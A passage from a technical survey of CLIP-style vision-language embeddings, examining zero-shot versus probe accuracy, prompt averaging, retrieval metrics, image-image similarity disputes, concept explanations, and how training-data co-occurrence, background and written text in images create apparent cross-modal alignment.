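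The difference has shrunk in newer and larger models but has not closed, as these ImageNet figures from *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* show:

| Model | Zero-shot | Trained classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63% | 77% | 14 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 73% | 84% | 11 points |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 72% | 83% | 11 points |
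| SigLIP | 73% | 83% | 10 points |
| SigLIP 2 | 75% | 84% | 9 points |

In many zero-shot errors, the right class still ranks near the top. The smallest CLIP model ranks the right class first for 60% of images and among the top five for 85%.

Part of the difference comes from information in the image embeddings that the prompts' directions miss. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, trained every combination of five image encoders and six text encoders. For most image encoders, zero-shot performance rose with the size of the text encoder up to a point and then fell, while linear probes on the images kept improving or levelled off. Since the classes were no harder to read from the image embeddings, the drop came from a worse match between text and images. Applying a stronger weight penalty only to the text encoder raised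 one affected model's average score by 2.3 points, to 39.3%. These models learned from at most 12 million image-text pairs, and the effect may fade with more data.

Zero-shot classification sometimes fails because of the class name. *LiteEmbed* (2026) reports that CLIP with text prompts reaches only 3.49% accuracy on TV100 and 7.68% on a set of emerging fashions, two collections of rare classes. Replacing each prompt with the average embedding of four reference photographs helped mainly on datasets like these. CLIP can evidently separate some of these classes better from photographs than from names, though a text description might work where the name fails.

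A trained probe also learns regularities of the dataset it was trained on, so its advantage over the prompts doesn't measure only what the prompts miss. When CLIP's developers fitted a probe to ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven related datasets collected in different ways fell slightly. Much of the gain therefore came from regularities of ImageNet rather than from better class directions. A fairer comparison would train the probe on one dataset and test both the probe and the prompts on another.

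Class prompts can also be useful as a group even if each one misses the best direction for its own class. *DEFTS* (2026) finds that the subspace they span is highly discriminative when a few labelled images are available. This finding is informative only when there are fewer classes than dimensions, since the prompts could otherwise span the whole space.

### Why the right order is enough

Suppose a dog photo has a cosine of 0.26 with "dog", 0.24 with "cat" and 0.15 with "car", so the model classifies it correctly. If the user adds the label "wolf" and its cosine with the photo is 0.27, the model gets the same photo wrong, although its representation of dogs hasn't changed.

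As with trained probes, a poorly aligned direction can score very well on an easy list. Say that the average dog photo and the average cat photo are 0.6 apart, and that the difference between the two prompts has a cosine of only 0.2 with the difference between those averages. Measured along the prompts' direction, the two groups of photos are 0.12 apart, so each lies 0.06 from the midpoint. If single photos vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.03 and the boundary falls at the midpoint, accuracy is

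$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.06}{0.03}\right)=97.7\%.$$

If the average dog and wolf photos are only 0.2 apart and the cosine is still 0.2, each group's average lies 0.02 from the midpoint along the text direction, and accuracy is 75%. The image and text directions match as weakly as in the previous example, but the lower accuracy makes the match look mediocre instead of excellent.

The boundary may also be off the midpoint, because zero-shot classification has no bias term to move it there. Shifting the boundary by 0.03 lowers accuracy to 92% for dogs and cats and to 66% for dogs and wolves.

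*Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) reports that CLIP failed to sort 300 video frames into four levels of engagement. The matching prompt did not have the highest average similarity for any level, under any of three wordings. The paper attributes the failure to the narrow range of the similarities, about 0.07 in total, but a later example shows that CLIP can detect a wrong object in a caption from differences half that size. The paper also concludes that engagement has no separable direction in CLIP's space, because frames clustered by person and lighting on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. Such a map can hide a weaker direction. A linear probe trained on some people and tested on others would be a proper test.

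### Prompt wording and random words

A single prompt gives a noisy estimate of a class's text direction. Some class names are ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for the crane that lifts loads and another for the bird, and a "boxer" can be a dog or an athlete. In the original CLIP paper, writing "a photo of a" before the class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 prompts added another 3.5. A researcher should therefore try several wordings before concluding that a concept has no usable text direction.

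A popular method asks a language model for visual features of each class and averages prompts such as "a waffle, which has a round shape". Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the features with random words and strings of characters. They used CLIP ViT-B/32 on eight datasets:

| Prompts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| "A photo of a" and the class name | 57.34% |
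| GPT-3's features for each class | 58.56% |
| Randomly chosen GPT-3 features, the same for every class | 58.16% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| Plain prompt with a broad category, such as "food" | 58.96% |
| Random words and a broad category | 59.47% |
| Random words, GPT-3's features and a broad category | 60.21% |

Random words did as well as descriptions. With two other CLIP image encoders they did slightly worse, by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

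Averaging can explain why nonsense helps. Write the embedding of class $j$ with ending $r$ as

$$c_j+e_r+n_{jr},$$

where $c_j$ belongs to the class, $e_r$ is the ending's effect on every class, and $n_{jr}$ is the remaining effect of that particular combination. If every class gets the same endings, $e_r$ adds the same amount to every class's score and cannot change the ranking. Averaging over $R$ endings leaves $c_j$ intact and shrinks the noise $n_{jr}$ by a factor of $\sqrt R$ if its values are independent. With 30 endings, the number that Roth and colleagues used, the factor is about 5.5. The endings need to vary, but they don't need to mean anything.

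Roth and colleagues also scored each class by its best-matching feature instead of the average over its features. Accuracy fell, though one would expect it to rise if CLIP were recognising waffles by their shape.

The meaning of a prompt does help in some cases. Adding a broad category to the plain prompt raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, more than half of which came from satellite images, where accuracy rose from 41% to 49%. On bird photographs, *Improved Zero-Shot Classification by Adapting VLMs with Text Descriptions* (2024) found that captions people had written for individual pictures made better class prompts for CLIP than GPT-4's descriptions of the species. The number of texts per class could account for some of that advantage. To show that CLIP uses their content, descriptions have to outperform the same number of random texts of similar length.

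### What Recall@1 rewards

Recall@1 marks a model wrong if it chooses a different caption that fits the photo equally well. It also gives full credit for a correct match even when the model could reject all the other captions just from the objects they mention.

How far a list of objects can carry a model depends on the size of the collection. Imagine a model that recognises every object but nothing else, and suppose that any two captions have a one-in-a-thousand chance of listing the same objects. The model has to guess among the captions that tie. With $N$ captions, the expected number of wrong captions in the tie is about $\lambda=N/1000$, and the expected Recall@1 is

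$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda}}{\lambda}.$$

A model that cannot distinguish colours, relations or numbers has a Recall@1 of 88% with 256 captions and 20% with 5,000. A Recall@1 score therefore means little without the size of the collection and some measure of how similar its items are.

Models can also rank in opposite orders on retrieval and zero-shot classification. *GoldiCLIP* (Mohan, Souri and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained on 30 million images with detailed machine-written captions to SigLIP 2, which was trained on 10 billion images.

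| Test | GoldiCLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, text to image, Recall@1 | 55.5% | 52.5% |
| COCO, image to text, Recall@1 | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| Finding an image from one detailed sentence (DOCCI), Recall@1 | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Zero-shot, average of ten datasets | 55.1% | 81.2% |
| Zero-shot, CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| Zero-shot, car models | 34.5% | 93.4% |
| Zero-shot, aircraft models | 6.6% | 54.8% |

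The two models score similarly on ordinary objects. The large differences are on specialised names, which seldom appear in a smaller collection with generic captions. Mohan and colleagues also suspect that the range of concepts in the training data and the coarseness of the captions explain the gap. A model can therefore match everyday scenes with sentences very well and still have a low average in zero-shot classification because it lacks specialised vocabulary.

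### Hard negatives and text-only shortcuts

Benchmarks with hard negatives remove easy distractors. ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) pairs each image with a correct caption and an incorrect one made from the same words, for example by swapping two attributes or reversing a relation. Knowing which objects are in the image therefore doesn't help to choose between the captions. CLIP does poorly on such tests, although probes can detect which attributes belong to which objects within each modality.

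Rearranging a caption's words often produces nonsense, which creates another shortcut. A language model can correctly choose "a man riding a horse" over "a horse riding a man" without seeing the picture. SugarCrepe, a later benchmark, tries to remove this shortcut. It uses a language model to write fluent, plausible incorrect captions, then filters them so that text-only models cannot systematically favour the correct ones.

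The same bias can enter CLIP's own scores. Let $y$ be the correct caption, $y'$ the altered one and $\bar x$ the average image embedding. The preference for the correct caption has two parts:

$$x\cdot(y-y')=\bar x\cdot(y-y')+(x-\bar x)\cdot(y-y').$$

The first part is the same for every image, so it reflects only the texts, while the second depends on the image. If the first is 0.010 and the second is −0.004, the sum is 0.006 and the model answers correctly, even though the image-dependent part points to the wrong caption. Researchers can estimate the first part by scoring both captions against unrelated photographs. They can also control for it by making each caption correct for one image and wrong for another, as in the colour-swapped scenes of Koishigarina and colleagues, so that a model that ignores the images scores exactly 50%.

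*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) changes one object, colour or number in a human-written caption and checks whether the model still prefers the original:

| Changed word | CLIP ViT-B/16, average difference | CLIP prefers the original | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.037 | 95.5% | 46.6% | 69.5% |
| Colour | 0.015 | 82.7% | 47.7% | 60.8% |
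| Number | 0.004 | 66.5% | 49.3% | 60.7% |

CLIP could succeed with objects using only a list of the objects present, since the change replaces one object with another. The difference for numbers is so small that a preference for the original wording could explain all of it.

The SigLIP results are hard to believe, because a model that classifies ImageNet with 73% accuracy must be able to tell a caption with the right object from one with the wrong object. A fault in how the experiment prepared texts for SigLIP seems more likely than the paper's explanation, which is that SigLIP's loss scores each image-text pair separately and so doesn't train the model to rank captions. Zero-shot classification also requires ranking texts, and SigLIP does it well.

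### The dispute over image-image similarities

Much of the evidence on common similarity structure relies on cosine similarities between images, which CLIP's loss never uses directly. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross the Gap* that these similarities are therefore unreliable, and call the problem "intra-modal misalignment". Two captions at distance $r$ from the same photo can be anywhere from 0 to $2r$ apart, as can two images at distance $r$ from the same caption.

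Mistretta and colleagues tested the idea by converting images into text embeddings. For each query image, they searched for an artificial word $v$ that brought the embedding of the text "a photo of $v$" as close as possible to the image's. They then used this text embedding to search for similar images. They measured mean average precision, which is 100 if every relevant image ranks above every irrelevant one. Over 15 datasets, conversion raised it by 2 to 3 points in all five models tested, for example from 52.0 to 55.3 in CLIP ViT-L/14. The converted embedding cannot contain more information about the picture than the original, so they attribute the gain to the models being better trained to compare text with images than images with each other.

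Two further results support them. Using the same converted embeddings for zero-shot classification lowered CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy from 61.9% to 56.4%, because this time the conversion replaced an image-text comparison with a text-text one. In SLIP, a CLIP-like model trained with an additional loss on pairs of images, conversion barely improved image search.

In March 2026, Herzog and Wang, in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, challenged both the theory and the evidence. Their theoretical point is that an image has similarities with many texts, not one. Take $d$ texts, put their embeddings in the rows of a matrix $Y$, and let $s$ be the list of an image's similarities with them. Then

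$$s=Yx,\qquad x=Y^{-1}s,$$

so the similarities with the texts determine the image embedding, and with it every image-image similarity. The paper says that distinct texts are enough for this, but they must in fact be linearly independent.

The argument refutes the claim that images can move freely while their similarities to texts stay fixed, but it does not show that the resulting similarities between images are good. The constraint is also weak in directions where texts vary little. If texts differ by only 0.01 along some direction, an error of 0.001 in a similarity moves the recovered image by 0.1 along it.

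The experiments are more persuasive. On an easy set of cat and dog photos, CLIP scored 87.1 when the search query was a photo and 99.3 when it was text. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from images alone, scored even lower with photo queries, at 81.8 and 84.3, which counts against earlier work that read CLIP's gap as a sign of misalignment. Herzog and Wang blame the ambiguity of the task, because a photo of a cat on a sofa could be a query for cats or for sofas, while the word "cat" specifies cats.

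If they are right, discarding details unrelated to the main object should help every model. They took prompts for the ImageNet class names and found the directions along which the prompts vary most. They kept the top directions, half as many as the space has dimensions, and compared images only within that subspace. The table gives mean average precision over 13 datasets.

| Model | Image-image loss in training | Original images | Query converted to text | Images projected onto class-name directions |
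|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | No | 41.6 | 42.9 | 49.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | No | 53.7 | 57.0 | 61.3 |
| SigLIP | No | 57.2 | 60.0 | 62.8 |
| SLIP | Yes | 35.6 | 35.7 | 39.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 58.6 | Not reported | 64.4 |

The projection beats conversion on average in every model where both were tried. It helps SigLIP 2 as much as SigLIP, so a missing image loss can't explain the gain. The projection lowered scores by 2.3 points for matching driving scenes by weather and by 1.0 point for matching them by time of day, which would be expected if it works by discarding background.

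The ambiguity account can also explain the drop in zero-shot accuracy. On this account, class prompts already select the relevant directions, so conversion adds nothing and loses some information. The account explains the results for SLIP less well, since projection helped there but conversion didn't. Herzog and Wang acknowledge that their experiments do not strictly disprove misalignment.

Magistri and colleagues improved image search in a third way, by removing the directions that the model's two projection matrices stretch unevenly. They interpret these directions as specific to one modality, but the result would be the same if the directions were simply irrelevant to the class labels. On balance, the evidence favours ambiguity as the main cause of poor image search. In a test of shared concepts, the cosine between two single images therefore also reflects whatever else the pictures have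 in common. To reduce this effect, researchers can average over many photographs or compare them within a subspace chosen for the concept.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

Uselis and colleagues asked in February 2026 what image embeddings must look like for classifiers to recognise familiar concepts in combinations absent from the training data. They require that linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts be correct on all combinations, and that their predicted probabilities be the same whichever permitted training set was used. They prove the result for a fixed encoder, concepts with two values each, and classifiers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. Every embedding must then be a sum with one part per concept,

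$$x=u_{1}+u_{2}+\dots+u_{k},$$

and the change in $x$ from switching one concept must be perpendicular to the change from switching any other.

A two-dimensional example shows why it matters whether the changes in color and shape are perpendicular. A blue sphere is at (0, 0), a red sphere is at (2, 0), and turning a sphere into a cube adds (1.5, 2). The embeddings are exact sums, but the two changes are not perpendicular. A color classifier trained with a logistic loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin. If the training set contains both spheres and the red cube, that boundary is the line where the first coordinate equals 1, so the classifier labels the blue cube at (1.5, 2) red. If the training set contains both spheres and the blue cube, the boundary tilts and the classifier labels the red cube correctly. If turning a sphere into a cube adds (0, 2) instead, both training sets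 give the same boundary and the classifier labels every object correctly.

Uselis and colleagues present zero-shot prompts as one case of this framework, but the theorem is about classifiers retrained on different sets of images, and fixed prompts don't have to meet its conditions. In the slanted example, the rule "red if $4x_1-3x_2>4$" classifies the colour of all four objects correctly, and "cube if $x_2>1$" does the same for shape. Success with prompts on new combinations therefore doesn't prove that the concepts are perpendicular.

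Existing models fit the predicted geometry only in part. In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, treating each embedding as a sum of one component per concept explained 40% to 60% of the variance relevant to the probes, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Embedding changes had an average cosine similarity of about 0.54 when the same concept varied and 0.09 to 0.12 when different concepts varied. In an untrained encoder, the similarity between changes in different concepts was 0.32. Models whose embeddings were closer to such sums were also more accurate on unseen combinations of concepts, with both trained probes and prompts.

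DINO models, which are trained without text, show the same pattern, so it reflects how models organise images and is not evidence that text directions match image directions. A sum of colours and shapes also can't fully describe a scene with several objects, because it leaves out which colour belongs to which object.

### Explaining predictions with concepts

Several methods break a zero-shot score into contributions from named concepts. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, introduced one called EZPC. It starts from the text embeddings of thousands of phrases, such as "has feathers", and adjusts them during training. With $a_j$ as the adjusted vector for phrase $j$, $x$ as the image and $c$ as the class prompt, the new score is

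$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}(x\cdot a_j)(c\cdot a_j).$$

A concept contributes a lot if both the image and the class name are similar to it. One part of the training loss keeps each $a_j$ close to its phrase, and the other keeps the predictions close to CLIP's.

The method's accuracy is close to CLIP's on most datasets. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on training classes and new classes is 68.2%, compared with 69.3% for CLIP. On all 1,000 classes, it is 48.1%, compared with 53.0% for CLIP. Two earlier methods, Z-CBM and SpLiCE, reach 46.2% and 30.0%.

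Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction because the contributions add up to EZPC's score, but that score only approximates CLIP's. The sum also doesn't show that the concepts are named correctly. For example, if two concepts have activations of (0.3, 0.1) for an image and (0.2, 0.4) for a class, their contributions are 0.06 and 0.04. Rotating both pairs by 90 degrees gives (−0.1, 0.3) and (−0.4, 0.2), with contributions of 0.04 and 0.06. The total is still 0.10, but the two concepts' contributions have swapped. Applying the same rotation to all $m$ activations of every image and class likewise preserves every prediction while changing the explanations.

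Only the part of the loss that ties vectors to phrases prevents this, and the experiments show a trade-off between keeping that tie and matching CLIP's predictions. With 100 times the usual weight on matching CLIP's predictions, accuracy rose slightly, to 69.2%, but unrelated concepts appeared among the top explanations. With a hundredth of the usual weight, the vectors stayed close to their phrases, but accuracy fell to 35.8%.

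Even at the recommended setting, some explanations describe the class rather than the picture. For photos of the sea, the top concepts included a hammock and a paddleboard that were absent from the photos, and the profile for the cardinal, a red bird, included "a pack of dholes". A test on one bird species gave good evidence, but only for one concept in that species. The strongest response to "a blue gray body" fell on the bird in 96.7% of images, compared with 1.7% for "a red face".

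An explanation should also show why one class scored higher than another. If "waves" contributes 0.06 to both "sea" and "lake", it doesn't help explain the choice between them. Replacing $c$ with the difference between the two class prompts removes these shared contributions. To check that a concept in the explanation reflects the image, a researcher can edit the image, for example by recolouring the bird, and see whether that concept's contribution falls while those of unrelated concepts stay the same.

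## How data statistics can produce apparent alignment

Photographs and their captions depict the same scenes, so whatever usually accompanies a concept in one tends to accompany it in the other. Testing a probe on a second modality is therefore not an independent check of which concept it detects. A "boat" probe that actually detects water may transfer well to captions, like the earlier "dog" probe that detected outdoor scenes.

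### Structure that text inherits from images

In trained CLIP, "dog" lies closer to "terrier" than to "tabby" among both images and texts. This looks like evidence that both encoders learned the same taxonomy, but Nguyen and colleagues give a simpler explanation in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (November 2026). They used the categories of WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. A category $u$ is in the right order if it is more similar to each of its subcategories $v$ than to any concept $w$ on another branch:

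$$\cos(h_u,h_v)>\cos(h_u,h_w),$$

where $h$ is the vector for a concept. The violation score is the share of concepts on other branches that are at least as similar to $u$ as its least similar subcategories are. Nguyen and colleagues averaged this score over 375 ImageNet categories, then repeated the measurement after shuffling which classes belonged to which branch.

| Image representation | Violations | Violations with the hierarchy shuffled |
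|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained image encoder | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| Trained CLIP | 3.0% | 32.9% |
| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

Raw pixels already follow the hierarchy much better than chance. This may be because related animals often have similar shapes and colours and appear in similar places, though Nguyen and colleagues leave the cause open. An untrained encoder roughly preserves the hierarchy, and training strengthens it. Text embeddings acquire it only in training.

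The shuffled scores for images are below 76% because the vector for a broad category is the average of its subcategories, so it resembles them even when the grouping is arbitrary. A more serious artefact arose when the same pictures contributed to both a category and its subcategories. Random vectors then had a violation score of only 1.2%, which would look like a nearly perfect hierarchy. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimated the category and subcategory vectors from separate halves of the data, which barely affected the scores for real images.

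#### How the transfer works

The proof holds the image embeddings $z_j$ fixed and lets training move only the text vectors. Each caption names either the exact class of its picture or a broader category, so a photo of a labrador may have the caption "labrador", "dog" or "animal". With a simplified contrastive loss and a penalty on the length of the text vectors, the best vector for caption $k$ satisfies

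$$a_k\;\propto\;\bar z_k-\xi_k\,\bar z,$$

where $\bar z_k$ is the average of the images with that caption, $\bar z$ is the average of all images, and $\xi_k$ is a number that depends on how common the caption is. The loss pulls the text vector towards each of its own images and pushes it weakly away from the others, and the penalty stops it from growing without limit. The word "dog" therefore ends up near the average of the dog photos. Nguyen and colleagues prove an approximate version for CLIP's usual loss when the penalty is strong enough.

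A two-dimensional example shows how the hierarchy arises. Terriers are at (1, 0.2), spaniels at (1, −0.2), tabby cats at (−1, 0.2) and Siamese cats at (−1, −0.2), so the average of all images is zero. If captions use "dog" equally often for terriers and spaniels, its vector points along (1, 0) and has a cosine of 0.98 with "terrier" and −0.98 with "tabby". If they instead use "dog" equally often for terriers and tabbies, the vector points along (0, 1) and has a cosine of 0.20 with both. Captions that group the pictures consistently are enough to produce the first result, even if the text encoder has no information about biology.

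Nguyen and colleagues calculated the best text vectors for real image embeddings under the simplified loss. As a control, they shuffled the broader captions among the images, keeping each caption's frequency the same.

| Fixed image embeddings | Violations among images | Violations among texts | Violations among texts, captions permuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 25.6% | 27.1% | 61.6% |
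| OpenAI's CLIP | 3.0% | 9.6% | 54.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 2.4% | 8.4% | 54.2% |

The first row matters most for tests of shared concepts. Text vectors fitted to the output of an untrained image encoder still follow the hierarchy about as well as raw pixels do. Errors among the images also carry over to the texts. With OpenAI's CLIP, 9.2% of all comparisons were in the wrong order among texts, but among the comparisons that were wrong for images, 79% were also wrong for texts.

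The theorem doesn't apply to these real embeddings, because they don't meet its conditions. Its bound allows each text vector to shift in the worst possible direction, but in practice they all shift along the average image, and most of the effect cancels. Support for the mechanism in practice comes instead from the calculations and from a further experiment, in which Nguyen and colleagues trained both encoders from scratch on ImageNet. Text violations were lowest with captions drawn from the hierarchy, fell less when every caption named only the exact class, and stayed high with permuted captions.

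The mechanism produces a real match between image and text directions, since the text vector is close to an average of image vectors. A similar hierarchy in both modalities is therefore weak evidence that the text encoder has independently learned what a mammal is, which particularly weakens the case for shared concepts based on common similarity structure. A better test would use concepts whose appearance and category disagree. Dolphins look like sharks but are mammals like cows, so a "dolphin" vector that is closer to "cow" than visual similarity would predict contains information from another source. Inheritance also doesn't fully explain the hierarchy, because violations among images fall from 27.9% to 3.0% during training, an improvement the theory doesn't account for.

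### How often a concept appears in training

Some concepts may seem better aligned than others only because the model saw more examples of them. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted 4,029 concepts in five pretraining collections. They counted an image-caption pair if the caption contained the word and an image tagger also found the concept in the picture. Across CLIP models of several sizes, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of this count $f$:

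$$\text{accuracy}\approx\alpha+\beta\log_{10}f.$$

If $\beta$ is 10 points, going from 10,000 examples to 100,000 raises accuracy by 10 points, and the next 10 points require another 900,000 examples.

Udandarao and colleagues also collected photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as "wormsnake" and "ocarina". CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these than on ImageNet. Among high-capacity models, however, each additional point on ImageNet corresponded to about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for better models.

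Comparisons between kinds of concept can be misleading when some kinds appear more often in the training data. Suppose image and text directions have an average cosine of 0.5 for animals and 0.2 for musical instruments. Instruments may be harder to align, or the training captions may mention them a hundred times less often. Comparing animals and instruments that appear equally often would separate the two explanations, but this requires a model with public training data.

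In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) extended the count to combinations of objects. They selected retrieval examples whose objects each appeared in the pretraining data, but never all in the same example. They predicted CLIP's success on these examples from the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies. For two objects with frequencies of 1,000,000 and 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, so a rare object lowers the prediction a lot even when the other is very common.

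The prediction worked consistently across models. When CLIP searched for images from a caption, recall was about the same for new and familiar combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP has an independent understanding of each object class, but they define a new combination broadly. A picture of a boat, a dog, a bench and a kite counts as new if no training example had all four, even if boats and dogs often appeared together. In searches for a caption from an image, 89–98% of the test examples were new in this sense. They acknowledge that pairs within a combination need separate study.

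### What usually appears with the concept

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words appear together than they would if they were independent:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

In a hypothetical set of a million captions, 10,000 contain "boat", 50,000 contain "water" and 2,000 contain "desert". If the words were independent, "boat" and "water" would appear together in 500 captions, and "boat" and "desert" in 20. If the actual counts are 5,000 and 2, the PMI is log 10 = 2.3 for the first pair and log 0.1 = −2.3 for the second. Dividing by each word's frequency means a pair doesn't get a low score just because one of its words is rare.

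Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of word pairs in the captions of LAION-400M. They chose 200,000 pairs, each combining an ImageNet class with another visible thing, then used a language model to write a caption for each pair and generated a picture from each caption. They tested how accurately a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M identified the ImageNet class in these pictures. Accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the average PMI of the words in the caption, and was 18 points higher for the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. Using only the PMI of the chosen pair, the correlation was 0.97 and the difference was 14 points (roughly 47% versus 33%).

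PMI predicts average accuracy very well, with a correlation of 0.99, but it is a weak predictor of whether the model will recognise the class in a particular picture. The 0.99 can't apply to single pictures, because the model's answer for each one is either right or wrong. If PMI is roughly normally distributed and its effect is linear, an 18-point difference in accuracy between the extremes of PMI implies a correlation of only about 0.09 for individual pictures.

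The image generator also learned from real data, so it may draw rare combinations less well. Qu and Xie reduced this problem by pasting a small picture of a second object onto real ImageNet photographs. The correlation was 0.75, and the difference between the extremes was 10 points. Further training on such edited photographs cut the difference to 1 point on new examples of the same kind but barely changed it on the fully generated pictures. The model had adapted to pasted objects without becoming less dependent on context in general. Larger models narrowed the original difference only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

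Qu and Xie's results are compatible with those of Wiedemer and colleagues. A "boat" direction that partly encodes water can still rank boats above benches in a search, but it can also make a boat in a desert harder to recognise.

#### How "boat" can mean "water" in both modalities

Suppose image and text embeddings share no direction specific to boats. A boat moves an image embedding by 1 along one direction and a text embedding by 1 along a perpendicular direction. Water moves both embeddings by 2 along the same third direction. Water appears in 90% of boat photos and 10% of other photos, and in 70% of boat captions and 5% of other captions.

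The difference of means for "boat" among images is then 1 along the image boat direction and 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 along the water direction. Among texts it is 1 and 2 × (0.7 − 0.05) = 1.3. The cosine between the two is

$$\frac{1.6\times1.3}{\sqrt{1+1.6^2}\,\sqrt{1+1.3^2}}=0.67.$$

This is higher than the average of 0.49 that Lee, Kwon and colleagues found for everyday objects, even though all of it comes from water. Transfer would also look good, because a probe that detects only water would correctly classify 82.5% of a balanced set of captions as being about boats or not.

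The problem is visible within one modality, where the image directions for "boat" and "water" have a cosine of 0.98 when there are equal numbers of photos with and without boats. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found the same kind of overlap in image classifiers. In photographs of celebrities, the directions for "beard" and "necktie" were similar because beards and neckties are both common in pictures of men. They added a training penalty for concept directions that are not perpendicular. This made the directions almost completely perpendicular, and each still detected its own concept nearly as well.

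Perpendicular directions are not necessarily the right ones, however. Erogullari and colleagues note that a very strong penalty would produce arbitrary perpendicular directions. In a cross-modal test, the penalty could also rotate the "boat" direction differently for images than for texts. Collecting examples of boats away from water and water without boats takes more work, but it removes the correlation from the data.

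#### Whether the background causes the errors

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) describes a real case like the boat example, in which CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a small bird, from the surrounding water. Their method groups an image's patches into regions, blocks the encoder's attention to one region at a time, and measures how much the image's similarity to the class prompt falls. A large fall when the water is blocked and a small one when the bird is blocked shows that the right answer came from the background.

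They also used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes against 20 backgrounds each. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. It hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others, so an average over many concepts can hide a few that CLIP recognizes almost entirely from their surroundings.

A fall in accuracy on unusual backgrounds doesn't prove that the model relied on the usual ones. On an earlier benchmark of animals in common and uncommon settings, CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set. Agarwal and colleagues could attribute only 6.2% and 7.3%, respectively, to the background. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Pose, scale and viewpoint also differed between the two sets. The same caution applies to Agarwal and colleagues' own edited images, since an editing model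 can alter the object along with its surroundings.

### Written words in images

An image encoder can also match a picture with a word by reading text in the picture. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes a typographic attack in which Goh and colleagues attached handwritten labels to objects, and CLIP classified the objects as whatever was written on the labels. A later benchmark, SCAM, tested 99 vision-language models and found that such attacks reduced accuracy by an average of 26%.

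Ordinary web photographs contain shop signs, packaging and book covers, so a model's ability to read can influence a concept test even without a typographic attack. Suppose that 20% of boat photos contain the word "boat" and no other photos do. Suppose also that seeing a boat shifts a photo's embedding in a direction perpendicular to the text direction for "boat", and that reading the word shifts it by the same distance along the text direction. The image and text directions then have a cosine of 0.2/√1.04, or about 0.20, even though the appearance of boats contributes nothing to their alignment. In 768 dimensions, this is more than five standard deviations above the average for random directions.

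Researchers have tried to separate reading from seeing inside the model. According to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau showed in 2022 that the two are separable but did not locate the components responsible. *Dyslexify* (2025) searches for these components using attention weights, which become less reliable for this purpose in deeper networks. *Label-Free Localization* instead breaks down each attention head's output and traces which parts make the model follow the written word. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that intervening on the components it located makes object classification substantially more robust to misleading words, without retraining.

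These interventions would be useful in concept tests. If an image probe transfers to captions equally well with the reading components suppressed, reading probably didn't cause the transfer. A simpler check is to separately analyse the photographs that contain writing. To measure how strongly writing affects the probe, researchers can also add unrelated words to photographs with and without the concept.

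### Shortcuts and overlap in test data

Controlled datasets can also contain shortcuts. In PUG:SPAR, the two animals in each picture are either blue and red or grass-textured and stone-textured, and the left animal is always the blue or grass-textured one. Given the pair of attributes in a picture, an animal's side determines which one it has. A linear probe can therefore identify the attribute by adding a score for the pair to a score for the side.

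Koishigarina and colleagues kept each combination of animals and attributes in a single split of the data, but the shortcut remains because the rule about sides holds in every split. The captions may contain a similar shortcut. If they always name the left animal first, as in "blue elephant and red lion", the first animal in the caption is always blue or grass-textured. Image probes could then score 99% by using position in the picture, and text probes could do the same by using word order.

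In PUG:SPARE, the corrected version, any colour can appear on either side, against 4 backgrounds and in 3 depth arrangements. Image probes were almost as accurate on it, so most of their accuracy did not depend on the shortcut. The cosine between image and text probes was half as high, but this is harder to interpret because the new dataset also has different animals and twice as many attributes.

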